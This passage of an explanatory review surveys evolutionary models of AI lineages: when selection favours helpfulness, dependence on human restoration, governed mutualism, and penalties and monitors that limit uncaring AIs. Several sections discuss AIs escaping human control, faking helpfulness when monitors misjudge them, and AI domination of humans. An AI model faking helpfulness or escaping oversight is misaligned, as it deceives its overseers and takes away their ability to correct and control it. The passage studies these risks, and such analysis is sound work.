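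Helping slows a lineage's growth in normal times but insures it against failures. Suppose that people reward helping with perfect accuracy and the AI cannot restore itself. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first failure, then dies out. If helping uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources, a lineage in which half the copies help produces 5 per cent fewer new copies in a normal generation, but people can restore the helpful half after a failure. If failures happen in 5 per cent of generations, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when half its copies help.

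Benefits that go to everyone have no such effect. A lineage might make people richer and better able to maintain computers, but rivals that put no resources into helping would gain just as much. Selection favours helpfulness only if people give more to the lineages that help.

When people provide restoration but no other reward, and *q* is above one half, the helpful share that selection favours is

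*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)/(2*q* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*R*/(2*q* − 1),

or zero if this is negative, and 1 if it is above 1. *R* is the AI's own capacity to restore its copies, divided by the human capacity. The first term is the value of helpfulness as insurance. The second subtracts for help that people mistakenly give to self-serving copies, and the third for help that the AI no longer needs.

The table shows the share of copies that are helpful when failures happen in 2 per cent of generations and helping uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources.

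| Accuracy of human rewards (*q*) | *R* = 0 | *R* = 0.05 | *R* = 0.1 | *R* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selection favours no helpfulness if accuracy is below about 85.5 per cent, even in an AI that cannot restore itself at all. It also favours none if *R* is above about 0.20, when the AI has only about a fifth of the human capacity for restoration, even if people make no mistakes.

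Rewards in normal times can change this result. If accuracy is 90 per cent and helping reduces a copy's normal yield by 10 per cent, a regular reward worth 12.5 per cent of that yield is enough for selection to favour complete helpfulness. Customers already provide a similar reward when they pay for useful AI, so the two thresholds may matter less at present than the table suggests. But customers pay for what is useful to them, which may not be good for people in general.

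The model's main weakness is that nobody knows how often such failures would happen, because Lo and Zhao have no record of comparable events from which to estimate *p*. Developers can also keep backups, and may restore whichever system is most profitable.

Accurate rewards also require effort, because somebody has to check how AI systems behave, while everyone else may benefit without checking. In Lo and Zhao's model, when the benefit is shared equally, people who check leave fewer descendants, and selection eventually eliminates checking. Human evolution is far too slow for this to matter soon, but companies could be similarly tempted to leave the checking to others.

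### Whether selection deepens or erodes dependence

Lo and Zhao next let a lineage invest resources in restoring itself, with each unit of resources providing *ζ* units of restoration. Helping people also increases restoration, because people are more likely to restore a helpful copy. If *h* is the restoration that a copy receives when people choose to restore it, each unit of resources invested in helping provides (2*q* − 1)*h*/*c* units of restoration. Selection favours whichever investment provides more restoration per unit of resources.

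Take a case in which *p* = 0.05, *c* = 0.10, *q* = 0.95 and *h* = 1. The two options are equally good when

*ζ* = (2 × 0.95 − 1) × 1 / 0.10 = 9.

Just below 9, the fastest-growing lineage is helpful about 45 per cent of the time and invests nothing in its own restoration. Just above 9, it is never helpful and invests about 4.5 per cent of its resources in restoring itself. Helping people took the same share of its resources (45 per cent of 10 per cent), so the lineage devotes as much to securing its restoration as before, but people no longer benefit.

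Selection can therefore favour either dependence or self-reliance. While self-reliance takes a lot of resources, self-reliant lineages lose ground to those that rely on people, and selection preserves dependence. Selection could even remove a resource-intensive ability that a lineage already had, much as the Black Queen hypothesis predicts for microbes. But once technology reduces those resource needs enough, selection favours self-reliant lineages.

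Insect symbionts cannot regain independence so easily. Drift and selection remove a symbiont's genes, the host compensates, and the symbiont can then lose more. Hosts can also become more dependent, as Cornwallis and colleagues found in insects that moved to vitamin-poor foods. By contrast, Lo and Zhao's model includes no process by which accepting human help could damage an AI's ability to become independent later, so it cannot rule out such a process.

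AI systems are less likely than organisms to lose an ability permanently, because they change in a different way. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AI evolution as a directed walk through a tree of possible programs, because AI systems will help to design their successors. A designer can add a missing ability before the system has to manage without people, whereas mutations arise regardless of what an organism will need.

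Dependence could also weaken without any investment or new technology. If people can restore only a fixed amount, each AI copy gets less as the number of copies grows. With *p* = 0.05, *c* = 0.10, *q* = 0.98 and *R* = 0.1, selection favours a helpful share of about 38 per cent. If the number of copies grows fivefold, *R* rises to 0.5 and the helpful share falls to zero, although each copy is no better at restoring itself.

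If AI can keep growing without human help, its loss of helpfulness is permanent. If it cannot, failures occasionally reduce the number of copies. Each remaining copy can then get more help from people, which may make helpfulness advantageous again.

### Protection without much helpfulness

Selection may favour some helpfulness in AI, but less than people need. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity speeds up human population growth, that self-serving activity slows it, and that both effects strengthen as the amount of AI per person rises. They sampled 400,000 combinations of parameter values in which AI could not restore itself and people offered it only restoration. The helpful share was high enough to sustain human growth in only 2.4 per cent of them. Adding a regular reward worth 20 per cent of a copy's yield raised this to 36 per cent. They chose the parameter ranges for illustration,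 so neither figure is a forecast.

Even so, people can survive in the model if AI depends on them completely. In one simulation, selection favours a helpful share of 20 per cent, but people need 32 per cent. As AI spreads, the human population shrinks, so AI gets less help after each failure. The AI population then collapses, people recover, and AI begins to grow again. Lo and Zhao prove that, under their assumptions, an AI that cannot restore itself never drives the human population to zero.

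This protection is lost if an AI can restore itself. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations of this case from the same starting point, varying only the timing of failures. In 52 per cent of them, helpfulness reached the level people needed within ten human generations, and the human population then kept growing. In one run with few early failures, AI spread too quickly and humans declined towards zero.

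In this model, complete dependence protects people from extinction but not from a severe decline, since the proof gives no minimum population. The proof also assumes that the amount of AI per person falls when AI collapses. A similar assumption may not hold for inherited symbionts. Every aphid has its own *Buchnera*, so a decayed symbiont would do no less harm to each surviving aphid as the population fell. The decay of *Hodgkinia* could drive some cicadas extinct, even though the bacterium would die with them.

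### The case for governed mutualism

Institutions might keep the relationship good for both sides if dependence alone does not. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which people would rely on AI for tasks such as prediction and coordination, and AI would rely on people for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission. Chakraborty rejects simple obedience as a goal because human instructions can be incomplete or contradictory. AI could instead develop within limits, under rules that let people reverse its actions and challenge its decisions. Developers, regulators and the public would share oversight.

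Chakraborty illustrates the proposal with a simulation that scores how well humans, AI and institutions do together while conflict stays low. The score is 0.991 with moderate governance, 0.320 with none and 0.352 with too much, which stifles AI development. Chakraborty also varied the initial levels of AI development and governance, and 52.5 per cent of the combinations led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to domination by AI and 7 per cent to a state with little benefit. Domination mostly followed when AI was already highly developed at the start, which is an argument for setting up institutions early.

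The simulation is weak evidence that governance would work, because Chakraborty built the model so that governance reduces conflict. The paper presents the results as tests of the model's consistency, not as measurements of real societies. The model also has no equivalent of *θ*, so it cannot show whether governance would survive once AI no longer needed people.

Mohseni doubts that institutions would protect people. Institutions can protect a weaker party by penalising those who break the rules, but the penalty has to be large compared with what the stronger party can produce. With *x*ₕ = 0.2 and a fully independent AI that gives no weight to human welfare, people would have to be able to destroy more than 20 per cent of the AI's potential output. As AI grows more productive, the same amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of that output. If another AI enforces the rules, people's protection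 depends on how much weight that AI gives to their welfare.

Governance looks more promising while people still control which systems spread. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* predicts that humans will, at least initially, decide which AI systems receive computing power. Mohseni shows how strict people would have to be. If caring AIs leave 20 per cent of resources to people and uncaring ones keep everything, uncaring AIs have an advantage unless penalties remove it. Monitors who catch half of the uncaring AIs and take half the resources of each impose an average loss of 25 per cent, which is more than caring AIs give up, so uncaring AIs cannot spread. If monitors catch only 30 per cent, the average loss falls to 15 per cent and uncaring AIs can spread.

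Lo and Zhao find that penalties can also be too harsh. In their example, real helpfulness reduces an AI's replication by 10 per cent, faking it by 15 per cent and escaping human control by 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge one AI in ten. Selection favours real helpfulness only if the penalty for an AI judged self-serving is between about 12 and 56 per cent of its replication. Above that range, AIs that fake helpfulness replicate more than honest ones, because evaluators sometimes penalise honest AIs by mistake.

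Even successful control may have no lasting effect. If helping people lowers an AI's fitness by 5 per cent per generation, and people stop rewarding help when controls end, the ratio of fully helpful AIs to self-serving ones would fall to about 8 per cent of its earlier value after 50 generations. Lo and Zhao put 50 AI generations at roughly one human generation.

People also need enough skill to judge AI without relying on AI. Lo and Zhao find that selection among humans preserves this independence only to the extent that AI fails often enough to make independence worthwhile. If each human generation has a 6 per cent chance of a failure that only independent people can survive, and independence reduces reproduction by 30 per cent, selection favours independence in 20 per cent of people. More reliable AI would lower that share, and with it people's ability to penalise AI systems.

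Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model the loss of human skill, inspired by the shrinking genome of *Buchnera*. In their model, practice increases skill and delegation to AI reduces it. On a scale from 0 to 1, average human skill is 0.59 when AI capability is 0.85, but only 0.16 when AI capability is 0.90. Keeping 20 per cent of tasks free of AI preserves 92 per cent more skill than their baseline.

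The model also predicts that people who have lost nearly all their skill will barely recover, even without AI. But this follows from the assumption that people with almost no skill learn almost nothing, which is contradicted by every child who learns mathematics. The case for regular practice without AI is stronger because it requires only that people lose skills they do not use.
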